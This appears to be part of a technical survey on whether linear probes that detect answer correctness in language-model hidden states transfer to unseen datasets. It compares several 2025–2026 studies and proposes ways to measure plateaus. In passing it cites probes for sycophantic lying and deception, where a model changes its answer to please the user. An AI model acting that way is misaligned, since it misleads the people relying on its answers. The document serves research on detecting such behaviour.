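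The starting point also depends on which group comes first. With one training group, full fine-tuning transferred worse than the probe, but in the separate test with TruthfulQA as the only source, it did slightly better than either probe. Fine-tuning moved ahead as variety grew, and with all 14 groups it led by 7 to 8 points. Fine-tuning can change how the model represents an answer, while a linear probe only reads the existing representation. The lead means that the 41 datasets contain transferable information about correctness that the probe can't use. So if the probe's curve is flat at 14 groups, the cause may be the probe rather than a lack of variety in the data. However, Liu and colleagues trained for three epochs (passes through the data) on mixtures of fewer than 14 groups and for one epoch on larger ones, so the fine-tuning results don't all come from the same procedure.

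Heads are selected separately for each training dataset, so a probe trained on more datasets would normally also get more input features. They controlled for this by capping the number of heads per dataset at 160 divided by the number of datasets, which keeps the total at or below 160. The cap doesn't control for the quality of the heads, so a larger mixture can still improve transfer by identifying better parts of the model to read, even if it doesn't improve the probe direction. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, for example, adding two datasets to the original four changed the best common layer in three of six models, and in Qwen3.5 it moved from layer 20 to layer 29.

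### Why the gains should shrink

Simple geometry predicts a curve that rises quickly and then flattens. Suppose each dataset's difference of means is $w_d=s+u_d$, where $s$ is a shared direction and $u_d$ is specific to dataset $d$. Suppose also that the specific parts all have the same length and are orthogonal to $s$ and to each other. If every dataset supplies the same number of correct and incorrect answers, the difference of means for a mixture of $k$ datasets is the average of their separate ones:

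$$w=s+\frac1k\sum_{d=1}^{k}u_d.$$

Averaging leaves $s$ at full length but shrinks the specific parts, whose combined length falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. Write $\rho=\lVert u\rVert^2/\lVert s\rVert^2$ for the size of the specific part relative to the shared one. The cosine between the mixture's direction and the held-out dataset's own direction is then

$$\cos\theta_k=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\rho)(1+\rho/k)}}.$$

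Putting this into the earlier formula for transfer, with $\rho=3$ and an in-domain ceiling of 0.90, gives these scores:

| Source datasets | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out AUROC | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

More than half of the total rise in accuracy comes from the first four sources. Even with unlimited sources, accuracy stays well below 0.90, because no other dataset contains the part specific to the target. When $\rho$ is smaller, accuracy levels off at a higher value and after fewer sources. If the datasets share no direction, accuracy stays at 0.5.

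The model may also explain why adding the target dataset helped the difference of means so little in Liu and colleagues' experiment. One dataset out of 49 gets about a fiftieth of the weight in the average, so very little of its specific part ends up in the probe. Logistic regression doesn't have to average, so it can use a feature that matters on one dataset if the feature does little harm on the others. Real datasets break the model's assumptions, most obviously because related datasets share specific parts, so adding a fifth trivia dataset would cancel much less than the formula predicts.

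### Other measurements at more than one count

Few other experiments on correctness probes measure held-out performance at several dataset counts. Many papers train on one fixed mixture, so they report performance at only one count. For instance, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, trained on a large collection of question-answering datasets and tested on MMLU and a harder version of it.

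Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, compared training a probe on one dataset with training it on two, using the model's own answers. They used three multiple-choice datasets (MMLU, the reading exam RACE, and SWAG, which asks what happens next) and three short-answer ones (TriviaQA, SQuAD and the pronoun puzzles of Winogrande). Their probe was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and its input was the last token's activations at a middle layer. Within each group of three, they trained on one or both of two datasets and tested on the third. The table shows AUROC averaged over the three test datasets in each group.

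| Model and format | Average single source | Better single source | Both sources | In-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, multiple choice | 0.580 | 0.627 | 0.638 | 0.747 |
| Llama 2 7B, short answer | 0.606 | 0.652 | 0.654 | 0.790 |
| Mistral 7B, multiple choice | 0.676 | 0.710 | 0.716 | 0.795 |

Adding a second dataset raises $A(k)$, which averages over the choice of source, by 0.04 to 0.06. Compared with the better of the two sources alone, the gain is about 0.01 or less, and on TriviaQA the pair scored slightly below SQuAD alone (0.659 against 0.669). Most of the rise from one source to two therefore comes from not relying on a single bad source, and there is little sign that the probe learns anything from the pair that it couldn't learn from one of them alone. Training on both is still useful when the target has no labels to show which source is better.

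The same thing happens when combining source models instead of datasets. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) combines directions from several source models to classify the behaviour of another model. Average accuracy rose from 0.711 with one source model to 0.827 with two, mainly because one weak source was no longer used on its own. The spread between combinations fell to about a fifth of its former size.

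Yang and colleagues trained probes on TriviaQA, GSM8K or both to predict a model's success rate on a question. They evaluated the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared error of a predicted probability. The probe trained on both was often the best or second best on other math and trivia-style datasets, such as MATH and SimpleQA. On MMLU and GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the benefit was less consistent, and a probe trained on one dataset sometimes scored better. Adding a second dataset seems to help most reliably when the target resembles one of the two training datasets.

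None of these experiments shows where accuracy on unseen tasks levels off as datasets are added. Comparing one source with two can show that using both adds little over the better one alone, but not whether a fifth or a tenth would add more.

### How to draw the curve

Someone building a probe from a pool of datasets can plot a much better curve than the published ones with little extra work, because the stored hidden states can be reused for every training mixture. The first step is to set aside the test datasets and all closely related ones, including rewritten versions of the same questions. The remaining datasets are used for training.

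No single order of adding datasets is representative. In *HaluNet* (2025), a study of hallucination detectors, the best training dataset for a target varied with both the target and the model. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how much the first dataset can matter. A probe trained on statements about city locations scored 0.624 on statements about medical treatments, while one trained on medical treatments scored 0.818 on city locations. These scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a small pool one can try every combination, but 14 groups allow 3,432 different sets of seven, so about twenty random orders are more practical. These would take 280 fits, or at most 14 hours on an ordinary processor at the speed Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report, which is under three minutes per fit on 10,000 examples.

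*USA* (2026), a study of merging language agents from different domains, has a good format for the plot. Each point is the average over every combination of a given size, and a band around it runs from the weakest combination to the strongest. The width of the band shows how much accuracy depends on which datasets are chosen at each count. It should narrow as the number of datasets grows, partly because large combinations drawn from the same pool overlap.

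The total number of training examples should stay fixed as datasets are added. Otherwise the effect of variety can't be separated from the effect of volume, which can matter on its own. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), increasing the training data for deception probes from 39,000 to about 153,000 examples improved AUROC in every comparison, even though the data came from the same 28 families. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses a fixed budget in its fine-tuning experiments. The budget is 90% of the examples available in the smallest domain, so any single domain can fill it, and in a mixture of four, each domain supplies a quarter. Each domain's share of a mixture also uses the same rows as a single-domain run of that size, which removes one source of random variation from the comparison.

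If each dataset has 800 examples, keeping the training total at 800 means using 400 from each of two datasets, or about 57 from each of fourteen. A second curve that uses all 800 examples from every dataset is also useful, since adding a dataset usually brings more data in practice. The gap between the two curves measures how much the extra examples improve accuracy on unseen tasks.

The builder should choose the layer or heads and the penalty $\lambda$ again at every point on the curve, using only the sources in that mixture. Choosing them once on the whole pool would let the one-source probe benefit from thirteen datasets outside its mixture and make the curve look flatter than it is. Plotting AUROC alongside accuracy also helps, as do horizontal lines for the in-domain ceiling and the best baseline that needs no source dataset.

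Error bars for comparing two mixtures are best computed from the change in accuracy on each test dataset, because accuracy varies far more between the eight or so test datasets than between mixtures. In Liu and colleagues' results with 41 sources, the logistic regression scores run from 62.0% to 80.7%, which gives their average a standard error of 2.4 points. That standard error is little help in judging whether a larger mixture is better, since both mixtures are tested on the same easy and hard datasets. When the rest of the test dataset's task group was added to the mixture, the eight changes ranged from −1.9 to +6.5 points, with an average of 2.1 and a standard error of 0.9. The 95% interval for the average change runs from −0.1 to 4.3, and it should be wider still, because the eight datasets come from only three task groups and changes within a group tend to be similar.

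### When to call it a plateau

With few test datasets, almost any accuracy curve soon reaches a point where adding training datasets brings no statistically significant gain, and people often declare a plateau there. The interval just given includes zero, but it also includes a gain of 4 points, which most people building a probe would want.

A better rule is to first choose the smallest gain, $\delta$, that would justify collecting more data, before anyone sees the curve. If the pool contains $K$ sources, the plateau begins at the smallest $k$ for which the upper end of the 95% interval for $A(K)-A(k)$ is below $\delta$ and stays below it for every larger $k$. The rule compares each $k$ with the full pool because small gains can add up. If $\delta$ is 0.01, five additions that each raise the AUROC by 0.008 would all fall below the threshold, but together they raise it by 0.04.

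By this rule, with $\delta$ at 1 point, Liu and colleagues' results do not establish either a gain or a plateau between 41 datasets and the enlarged mixture. Narrowing the interval requires more test datasets, preferably from new task groups. Adding test questions within each dataset would help much less, except for small datasets such as CoPA, whose scores move in half-point steps and so are probably based on about 200 answers.

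Studies should report the accuracy at which a probe plateaus as well as the number of datasets it takes to get there. One measure is how much of the gap between the single-source score and the ceiling the mixture closes. Liu and colleagues give no score for a probe trained on each target alone, but their probe trained on everything can stand in for the ceiling. With TruthfulQA as the single source, training on the 41 datasets closes 60% of the gap for logistic regression and 94% for the difference of means. The difference of means closes more of the gap mainly because its ceiling is 7 points lower, and the two probes are only about a point apart on unseen tasks.

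A plateau also depends on the method. In *USA*, averaging the weights of the merged agents worked best with two source domains on mathematics and with three on coding and science, after which accuracy declined. With the same domains, a more careful merging method still scored 1.9 to 4.3 points higher with five sources than with one. When a probe stops improving, it is worth trying another type of probe or another layer on the same mixture before deciding that more datasets won't help.

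## What mixtures of three to six datasets achieve on a dataset left out

Most people building a probe can collect three to six datasets, more than Ha and Vo's pairs and far fewer than Liu and colleagues' 41. Two studies of mixtures this size seem to disagree. Cho and colleagues trained on three datasets and tested on a fourth, and for their best model the average AUROC rose from 0.66 with one source to 0.91 with three. Azizian and colleagues trained on six datasets, and their probe did much worse on a seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself.

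The two papers' results conflict partly because they use different baselines. Cho and colleagues compare mixtures with a single source dataset, while Azizian and colleagues compare them with in-domain training. A mixture can do much better than a single source and still fall well short of in-domain performance.

### Three sources with supplied answers

Cho and colleagues used TruthfulQA, SciQ, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and FEVER (claims to be checked as true or false). In all four, the model read answers it was given. They compressed each hidden state to five numbers with partial least squares, which finds directions in which the hidden states vary together with the labels, and then fitted a logistic regression to those numbers. The first direction is the difference of means, and the later ones capture remaining variation related to the labels. The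 probe is still linear in the hidden state.

The table shows AUROC averaged over SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. The ceiling comes from a separate experiment, where the probes were trained on each target and used eight numbers per hidden state instead of five.

| Model | TruthfulQA only | Three datasets, target left out | In-domain ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.677 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.501 | 0.538 | 0.704 |
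| GPT-2 Large | 0.509 | 0.561 | 0.728 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.621 | 0.729 | 0.870 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.532 | 0.848 | 0.898 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.648 | 0.799 | 0.901 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.660 | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.394 | 0.806 | 0.912 |

The mixture closes about nine tenths of the gap between the single source and the ceiling for Qwen2 7B, less than half for Llama 3.2 1B, and almost none for the smallest GPT-2. The paper's table of these results is easy to misread because its in-domain column gives the score on TruthfulQA, not the ceiling. That score is 0.901 for Qwen2 7B, so the mixture appears to have passed the ceiling, though it is still 0.03 below it.

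Cho and colleagues also break down the single-source results by dataset for six of the models. Each cell below gives the AUROC of the probe trained on TruthfulQA, then the AUROC of a probe trained on the column's dataset.

| Model | SciQ | CommonsenseQA | FEVER | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 0.676 / 0.953 | 0.682 / 0.897 | 0.720 / 0.934 | 0.237 / 0.984 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.607 / 0.883 | 0.574 / 0.819 | 0.759 / 0.898 | 0.325 / 0.986 |
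| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.611 / 0.830 | 0.604 / 0.719 | 0.679 / 0.881 | 0.181 / 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.541 / 0.641 | 0.522 / 0.621 | 0.612 / 0.863 | 0.472 / 0.982 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.537 / 0.623 | 0.513 / 0.657 | 0.624 / 0.872 | 0.215 / 0.985 |
| GPT-2 | 0.542 / 0.579 | 0.480 / 0.546 | 0.507 / 0.837 | 0.266 / 0.977 |

The single-source averages in the two tables don't match. For Qwen2 1.5B, the average is 0.532 in the first table and 0.647 across the three datasets in the second. Measured against the second table's averages, the mixture's gain for Qwen2 is 0.20 instead of 0.32, and GPT-2 Medium's gain of 0.04 becomes a loss of 0.02. Mistral's gain of 0.41 is the largest in the study but probably the least reliable, because the transfer scores it is measured against had a standard deviation of about 0.20 across random seeds.

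For the mixtures, Cho and colleagues give separate gains only on SciQ and CommonsenseQA. These were 31 and 28 points for Qwen2 7B, 42 and 33 for Mistral 7B, and 24 and 23 for Llama 3.2 3B. If these gains come from the same runs as the averages, the change on FEVER was a gain of about 15 points for Qwen2 7B and a loss of about 2 for Llama 3.2 3B. An average gain of 15 points may therefore include a dataset that the mixture didn't help.

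### Why HaluEval is missing from the average

HaluEval is a collection of questions, passages and answers for testing hallucination detectors. Cho and colleagues leave it out of the average because its format differs so much from that of TruthfulQA, which pairs misconceptions with correct answers. The TruthfulQA probes ranked HaluEval's answers worse than chance for all six models in the table, although probes trained on HaluEval itself were almost perfect.

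They describe the two probe directions as essentially orthogonal, with an absolute cosine of 0.08. That can't fully explain Qwen2 7B's transfer score of 0.237, because the formula given earlier predicts a score between 0.43 and 0.57 for a cosine of that size and a ceiling of 0.99. The directions must partly oppose each other along the axes where HaluEval's hidden states vary most, and an ordinary cosine doesn't account for how much the states vary along each axis.

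The scores for the smallest GPT-2 suggest a reason. This model has 124 million parameters and little factual knowledge, and a probe trained on its SciQ hidden states reaches only 0.579, while one trained on its HaluEval hidden states reaches 0.977. The HaluEval probe most likely relies on how the wrong answers are written, and that cue happens to conflict with whatever the TruthfulQA probe learned.

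This makes excluding HaluEval reasonable if the aim is to study correctness. But it removes the most informative case for someone building a probe, because a new target dataset may be just as unusual. Cho and colleagues give no score for a mixture tested on HaluEval. Including HaluEval lowers the single-source average for Qwen2 7B from 0.69 to 0.58.

### A weak starting point

The mixture differs from the single source in more than the number of datasets. When SciQ is the target, the three sources are presumably TruthfulQA, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, so the mixture adds two datasets, and one of them might transfer well to SciQ by itself. The mixture also probably has about three times as many examples, although Liu and colleagues found that the number of examples mattered little.

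The averaging model from the previous section gives a rough idea of what count alone could do. With a ceiling of 0.934, a single-source score of 0.660 implies a specific part of size $\rho\approx2.7$. Three equally good sources should then reach

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(0.934)}{\sqrt{(1+2.7)(1+2.7/3)}}\right)\approx0.72,$$

and an unlimited number should reach about 0.78. The observed score was 0.905. Logistic regression can do better than a plain average, so the model doesn't prove anything, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the added sources were simply better than TruthfulQA.

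Independent evidence also suggests that TruthfulQA is a poor dataset to train on. Liu and colleagues' TruthfulQA probe transferred badly, whereas Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' TriviaQA probes transferred well to most of their targets. The cause may be the way TruthfulQA was built. Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2 7B whether each supplied answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as a score. The AUROC was 0.952 on SciQ, 0.931 on FEVER and 0.925 on CommonsenseQA, but 0.477 on TruthfulQA, where the model often endorses the misconception. Training on TruthfulQA therefore does not reward a probe for using the model's endorsement, which is almost sufficient on the other three datasets. Adding any one of those three to the training data could teach the probe to use it.

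These scores also give a baseline that needs no source dataset. It averages 0.936 on the three targets, while the three-source probe averages 0.905, so someone using Qwen2 7B would have done slightly better on these targets by asking the model. A probe has a clear advantage only on TruthfulQA, where one trained on that dataset scores about 0.93.

Training on every combination of the four datasets, and testing each probe on the datasets it hadn't seen, would separate the effect of the number of sources from the effect of which sources are used. That takes 14 fits per model (four single datasets, six pairs and four triples). If a probe trained on the best single source for each target does nearly as well as one trained on the triple, most of the reported gain comes from replacing TruthfulQA. Ha and Vo found roughly this with pairs.

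### Six sources with the model's own answers

Azizian and colleagues had three models, Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, answer questions from seven datasets: three that test general factual recall, plus SQuAD (reading comprehension), BioASQ (biology), SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) and GSM8K. The researchers read the hidden state at the token that ends the answer or the one before it, and at the last layer or three quarters of the way through the model. Every combination of token and layer gave similar results, so a poor choice of either doesn't explain the finding.

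For each target, they trained a logistic regression probe on the other six datasets combined. On all seven targets, its AUROC was well below that of a probe trained on the target itself. Such probes can also be weak in use, since at the default threshold they accepted an average of 52% of the correct answers and 34% of the incorrect ones.

A single linear probe trained on all seven datasets, including the target, performed only slightly worse than the seven specialised probes. So a linear probe can handle several datasets at once, as *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also found, and the loss comes from training without the target.

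Using a linear probe might itself limit transfer. If trivia and arithmetic need different directions, a single direction has to be a compromise, and a probe that could switch between directions might transfer better. Azizian and colleagues tested this with a mixture of 16 experts. Each expert is a small two-layer neural network that takes the hidden state as input, and a gating layer selects which experts to use for each answer. They trained the mixture on the same six datasets and chose the learning rate and other settings once with validation data from those datasets and once with results on the target dataset.

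The mixture performed worse than a linear probe trained on the target, even with the second method, which gives the mixture an unfair advantage. Overall, it did about as well as the linear probe trained on the same six datasets. The gate can only select among experts trained on the sources, so better switching can't help if none of them has learned a direction that works on biology questions. Azizian and colleagues found that combinations of the source directions couldn't match the target's own direction.

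However, Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned model beat their probe on unseen tasks. Training that changes the hidden states might therefore help, even though a more complicated classifier on fixed hidden states doesn't seem to.

### Three sources with the model's own answers

In a third study, *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained their probe on three datasets, as Cho and colleagues did, but graded the model's own answers. They mainly aimed to develop a new training method, and used the leave-one-dataset-out test to check it. They ran the test with Llama 3.1 8B and four datasets. Their basic probe is a small neural network that reads the last token's hidden state.

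The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. This score depends on the threshold, so a shifted threshold may account for some of the losses.

| Method | TriviaQA | MMLU | Natural Questions | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on the target | 77.1 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 75.7 |
| Probe trained on the other three | 73.9 | 56.2 | 65.8 | 67.5 |
| Asking the model whether it was right | 67.7 | 57.3 | 59.1 | 60.9 |
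| Comparing 15 sampled answers | 76.3 | 59.8 | 69.8 | 74.4 |

Leaving the target dataset out of training lowered the hidden-state detector's score by 3 points on TriviaQA, 14 on MMLU and 8 on average. MMLU scores also fell for the detectors that Mi and colleagues trained on the model's token probabilities (by 9 points) and on its attention patterns (by 13). On TriviaQA, the attention detector did better when trained on the other three datasets (74.1) than on TriviaQA itself (71.7).

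The three-source probe beats asking the model by 6 to 7 points on three of the datasets and trails it by 1 point on MMLU. The sampling method beats the probe on all four, but it needs 15 extra answers per question, and its threshold was tuned on labelled examples from the target, which favours it somewhat. A builder who can run the sampling should still include it as a baseline before collecting more source datasets.

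When Mi and colleagues had the model answer HaluEval's questions itself, the probe trained on other datasets lost 8 points, about the same as on Natural Questions. This fits the idea that the reversed scores in Cho and colleagues' experiment came from HaluEval's prewritten wrong answers, although the two studies also used different models and sources.

The new training method adds a second detector, which predicts whether the model's yes-or-no verdict on its own answer is right. A verdict is right when it is "yes" for a right answer or "no" for a wrong one, so once the verdict is known, each detector's prediction implies the other's. Training penalises the detectors when they disagree, and only the first is used afterwards. With the same three sources, the method raised held-out macro F1 by 3.2 points on average, compared with 1.3 points in-domain. On TriviaQA, it brought the held-out score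 to within 0.6 points of the in-domain one. Lu's finding that self-judgement transfers between domains would explain the larger gain on unseen data, but the improved probe may then be detecting whether the model endorses its answer rather than whether the answer is correct.

### Supplied answers or the model's own

The type of answer is probably the main reason for the disagreement. Qwen2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B are successive versions with hidden states of the same size. Probes on Qwen2 7B came within 0.03 of the ceiling with supplied answers and three source datasets, while probes on Qwen 2.5 7B fell well short with the model's own answers and six source datasets.

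Cho and colleagues measured the effect of switching from supplied answers to the model's own once, on CommonsenseQA with Qwen2 7B. They used multiple choice so that they could grade the answers exactly. The detector's AUROC was 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on the model's own. The second figure comes from 199 answers, so its standard error is roughly 0.04, far too small to explain the drop. However, they had trained the detector on supplied answers. Training it on the model's own might have recovered some of the loss, as it did in CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment. They also generated free-form answers to 300 TruthfulQA questions but reported no AUROC for them, because their two automatic graders often disagreed.

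Supplied answers may also lead the model to process different tasks more similarly, because it reads a finished claim and can respond to whether the claim fits what it has learned, whatever the subject. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a probe trained on one set of arithmetic statements transferred weakly to simple factual statements, but the AUROC rose to 0.96 when the prompt told the model to judge whether each statement was true. Azizian and colleagues, who used the model's own answers, found little or no transfer between the mathematics datasets and the factual ones.

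When the answers are the model's own, pooling datasets also lets a probe score well on the training data by recognising which dataset an answer came from, because the model's success rate varies between datasets. Supplied answers usually avoid this problem because they come in pairs, so half the answers in each dataset are correct. If a model gets 90% right on one dataset and 10% on another of the same size, a probe that uses only this shortcut would have an AUROC of 0.90 on the pooled training data but 0.50 within each dataset. Azizian and colleagues found that hidden states cluster by task, which makes the shortcut easy for a linear probe to learn. Balancing correct and incorrect answers within each dataset removes it.

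Noisy grading is a less likely cause of the gap between the transferred probe and the in-domain probe. Random grading errors pull both probes' scores towards 0.5 by the same factor, which narrows the gap. Errors that follow a pattern within one dataset can widen it, because the in-domain probe can learn the pattern and the transferred one can't.

One could test whether the answer type is responsible by taking Azizian and colleagues' seven datasets and storing two sets of hidden states for the same questions, one for supplied answers and one for the model's own. One would then train probes on each set, with balanced classes and one dataset left out at a time. Testing each probe on the other set as well would separate the difficulty of judging the model's own answers from the effect of training on the other type of answer.

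### How close the sources are to the target

Cho and colleagues' four datasets are fairly similar, since all involve short factual or everyday claims and none requires a calculation. Azizian and colleagues' seven include subjects, such as biology, with few or no similar datasets in the mixture. Mi and colleagues' results suggest that having similar datasets in the mixture matters for the model's own answers too. TriviaQA lost 3 points with Natural Questions among its sources, while MMLU, the only exam, lost 14.

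Similarity doesn't explain everything. The score on Natural Questions fell 7 points even with TriviaQA in the mixture. In Azizian and colleagues' experiment, scores also fell on the factual recall datasets, although each had two closely related datasets among its six sources, and probes trained on only one of those two had transferred well. The less related sources may have diluted the effect of the useful ones.

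A fair test would fix the number of sources and vary only how closely they relate to the target. With TriviaQA as the target, the test could compare a probe trained on Natural Questions, SimpleQA and SQuAD with one trained on the same number of examples from BioASQ, SVAMP and GSM8K. A third probe, trained on Natural Questions alone, would test for dilution. If that probe beats the six-source mixture, the builder should remove sources instead of adding them.

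### The class of model

The GPT-2 models gained almost nothing from the mixture. Cho and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether this is because the models are small or because they lack instruction tuning. Every model they tested below one billion parameters was a base model, trained only to continue text, and every larger one had further training to follow instructions.

The mixtures may have transferred poorly partly because some of the left-out datasets have little signal to detect. On SciQ and CommonsenseQA, even in-domain probes for the GPT-2 models scored only 0.55 to 0.66. On FEVER, however, in-domain probes scored 0.84 to 0.87, so the hidden states held a strong signal that probes trained on the mixtures did not detect. As with HaluEval, that signal may mostly reflect wording.

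Among the larger models, size doesn't predict the score well. The mixture for Qwen2 1.5B scored 0.848, above those for Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. The evidence on whether instruction tuning helps is mixed. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* reports that probes generally transfer better between sets of statements in chat models than in base models, except when trained on medical statements and tested on cities. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found the opposite for sycophantic lying, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. Liu and colleagues got a useful 41-dataset probe from the base version of Mistral 7B, so instruction tuning isn't necessary at that size.

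Comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model at several sizes would separate the two factors. But it wouldn't resolve the conflict between the papers, because all three of Azizian and colleagues' models are instruction-tuned and larger than GPT-2 Large.

### Compressing the hidden state

The two studies also differ in that Cho and colleagues compress the hidden state to five numbers, while Azizian and colleagues use all of its several thousand values. Compression can improve transfer without any new data. When trained only on TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues' probe on the full hidden state of Qwen2 7B scored 0.50 on SciQ, 0.47 on CommonsenseQA and 0.69 on FEVER. The five-number version scored 0.64, 0.61 and 0.79.

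Azizian and colleagues penalise large weights and choose the penalty strength $\lambda$ by cross-validation on the training data. If each validation fold contains answers from all six sources, this selects the penalty that works best on familiar datasets, which may be too weak for an unfamiliar one. Choosing the penalty by holding out one whole source at a time would match the real task better. Refitting the probes on the stored hidden states with this rule, and again with five-number compression, would show how much of the drop comes from the fitting method, without rerunning the language models.

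## Testing whether datasets share a correctness direction

Azizian and colleagues' six-source probes may have failed for either of two reasons. The model may encode correctness along a different direction in each domain, so that no number of datasets from other domains would be enough to find the target domain's direction. Or the domains may share a direction that six datasets weren't enough to isolate, in which case a larger mixture would help. Researchers compare the probe directions to find out which explanation is right.

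### The cosine between two probes

The standard measure is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors,

$$\cos(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top w_B}{\lVert w_A\rVert\,\lVert w_B\rVert}.$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the correct and incorrect answers form round clouds of equal spread, as in the transfer formula given earlier, the cosine determines the transfer score. For a target with a ceiling of 0.90, a probe would score 0.82 if its cosine with the target's own direction were 0.7, 0.74 if it were 0.5, and 0.55 if it were 0.1.

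Two random vectors with 4,000 values each have an average absolute cosine of about 0.013, so a cosine of 0.1 is small but well above chance. Two probes trained on different questions from the same dataset will have a cosine below 1, because each is estimated from limited data. This same-dataset cosine, rather than 1, is the right comparison for a cosine between probes from different datasets.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared correctness directions across datasets for supplied answers. They computed difference-of-means directions in three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using TruthfulQA, the dialogue part of HaluEval, and FaithDial, a set of information-seeking dialogues. The absolute cosines between datasets ranged from 0.075 to 0.154 and averaged 0.12. When they split TruthfulQA into two halves with no question category in common, the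 cosine between the halves averaged 0.85, so noise and a change of topic can't explain the low cosines between datasets.

Lee and colleagues go further and argue that the low cosines reflect different types of hallucination more than artefacts of how each dataset was made. Their control doesn't establish that, because both halves of TruthfulQA have the same format and style of wrong answer. A probe that relied on an artefact would also produce a high cosine within the dataset and a low one between datasets.

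They also ran a small comparison that held the dataset fixed and changed the type of answer. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the direction from TruthfulQA's supplied answers had a cosine similarity of −0.095 with the direction from the model's own answers to TruthfulQA questions. The supplied-answer direction scored 0.477 on the model's own answers, which is about chance. Changing the type of answer therefore changed the direction about as much as changing the dataset did.

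The correctness direction can also change with the layer and the prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compared probes trained on the same statements with and without an instruction to judge whether they were correct. For simple facts, the two directions were almost orthogonal in some layers, although different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones ("The city of Paris is not in Australia") between layers 4 and 10, which means it ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe transferred well. A comparison between datasets is informative only if the layer, token position and prompt match, and even then a low cosine similarity may hold only at that layer.

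### Evidence for separate directions

Azizian and colleagues make the most detailed case that correctness has no common direction, using the model's own answers. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of their seven logistic regression probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well to each other, had a cosine above 0.7. Across all 42 ordered pairs of datasets, the cosine correlated at 0.59 with the transferred probe's AUROC relative to the in-domain probe's.

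They describe cosines below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but cosines of 0.45 and 0.05 have very different consequences for transfer. They also treat the low cosines as the cause of the poor transfer, but a correlation of 0.59 accounts for only 35% of the variation, so much of it could have other causes. The evidence is also weaker than 42 pairs would suggest, because the cosine is the same in both directions and all the pairs come from seven datasets. Lee and colleagues report a higher correlation of 0.86, but from only six ordered pairs of three datasets.

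In a second test, Azizian and colleagues compared which parts of the hidden state each probe uses. They replaced the usual penalty on squared weights with a penalty on absolute values, $\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. These sparse probes did as well in-domain as the ordinary ones. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30% of their selected hidden-state values, while most pairs shared less than 15%.

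Low overlap between sparse probes is not strong evidence that their datasets have different correctness directions, because a sparse probe can select different values when retrained on similar data. When many values carry the same information, the sparsity penalty keeps only a few, and small changes in the data affect which ones. Lee and colleagues fitted sparse probes to five overlapping portions of the same dataset, any two of which shared three quarters of their examples. Only 4 of the top 20 values appeared in all five. A probe limited to 100 randomly chosen values still reached an AUROC of 0.840, so the signal was spread widely enough for two probes to detect it using different values.

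The third test is the most direct. Azizian and colleagues took the six probes trained on the other datasets and looked for the best weighted combination of them,

$$\theta_\alpha=\sum_{i=1}^{6}\alpha_i\,\theta_i,$$

choosing the weights $\alpha_i$ with labels from the target. Even with this help, the combination did worse than a probe trained freely on the target. The target's own direction therefore lies partly outside anything the six can build.

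That means the seven probes did not all find the same single direction, but the datasets could still share a direction alongside a component specific to each one. The six sources would fall short in the same way in the averaging model used earlier, which does have a shared direction.

In a fourth result, training one probe on all seven datasets worked about as well as training seven probes and adding up their weights. This shows that joint training behaves much like simple addition, which will matter for predicting how a mixture performs. Azizian and colleagues also conclude that the directions must be nearly orthogonal, because overlapping directions would have interfered with each other in the sum. That doesn't follow, because vectors that point the same way reinforce each other when added, and only opposed ones cancel.

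They also point out that hidden states cluster by task, and that the differences between tasks are much larger than the difference between right and wrong answers. But the clusters could still share a correctness direction, if right answers are shifted from wrong ones in the same way within each cluster.

### Directions from fifty questions

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report even lower cosines, this time for supplied answers. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong options from the hidden state of the right one, then averaged the 50 differences. They did this for ARC-Challenge (difficult school science questions), MMLU's high-school biology questions and TruthfulQA, in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. No two datasets' directions had a cosine above about 0.31 in any model, or above 0.10 in Llama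 3.1 8B. They conclude that these models have separate directions for different kinds of correctness.

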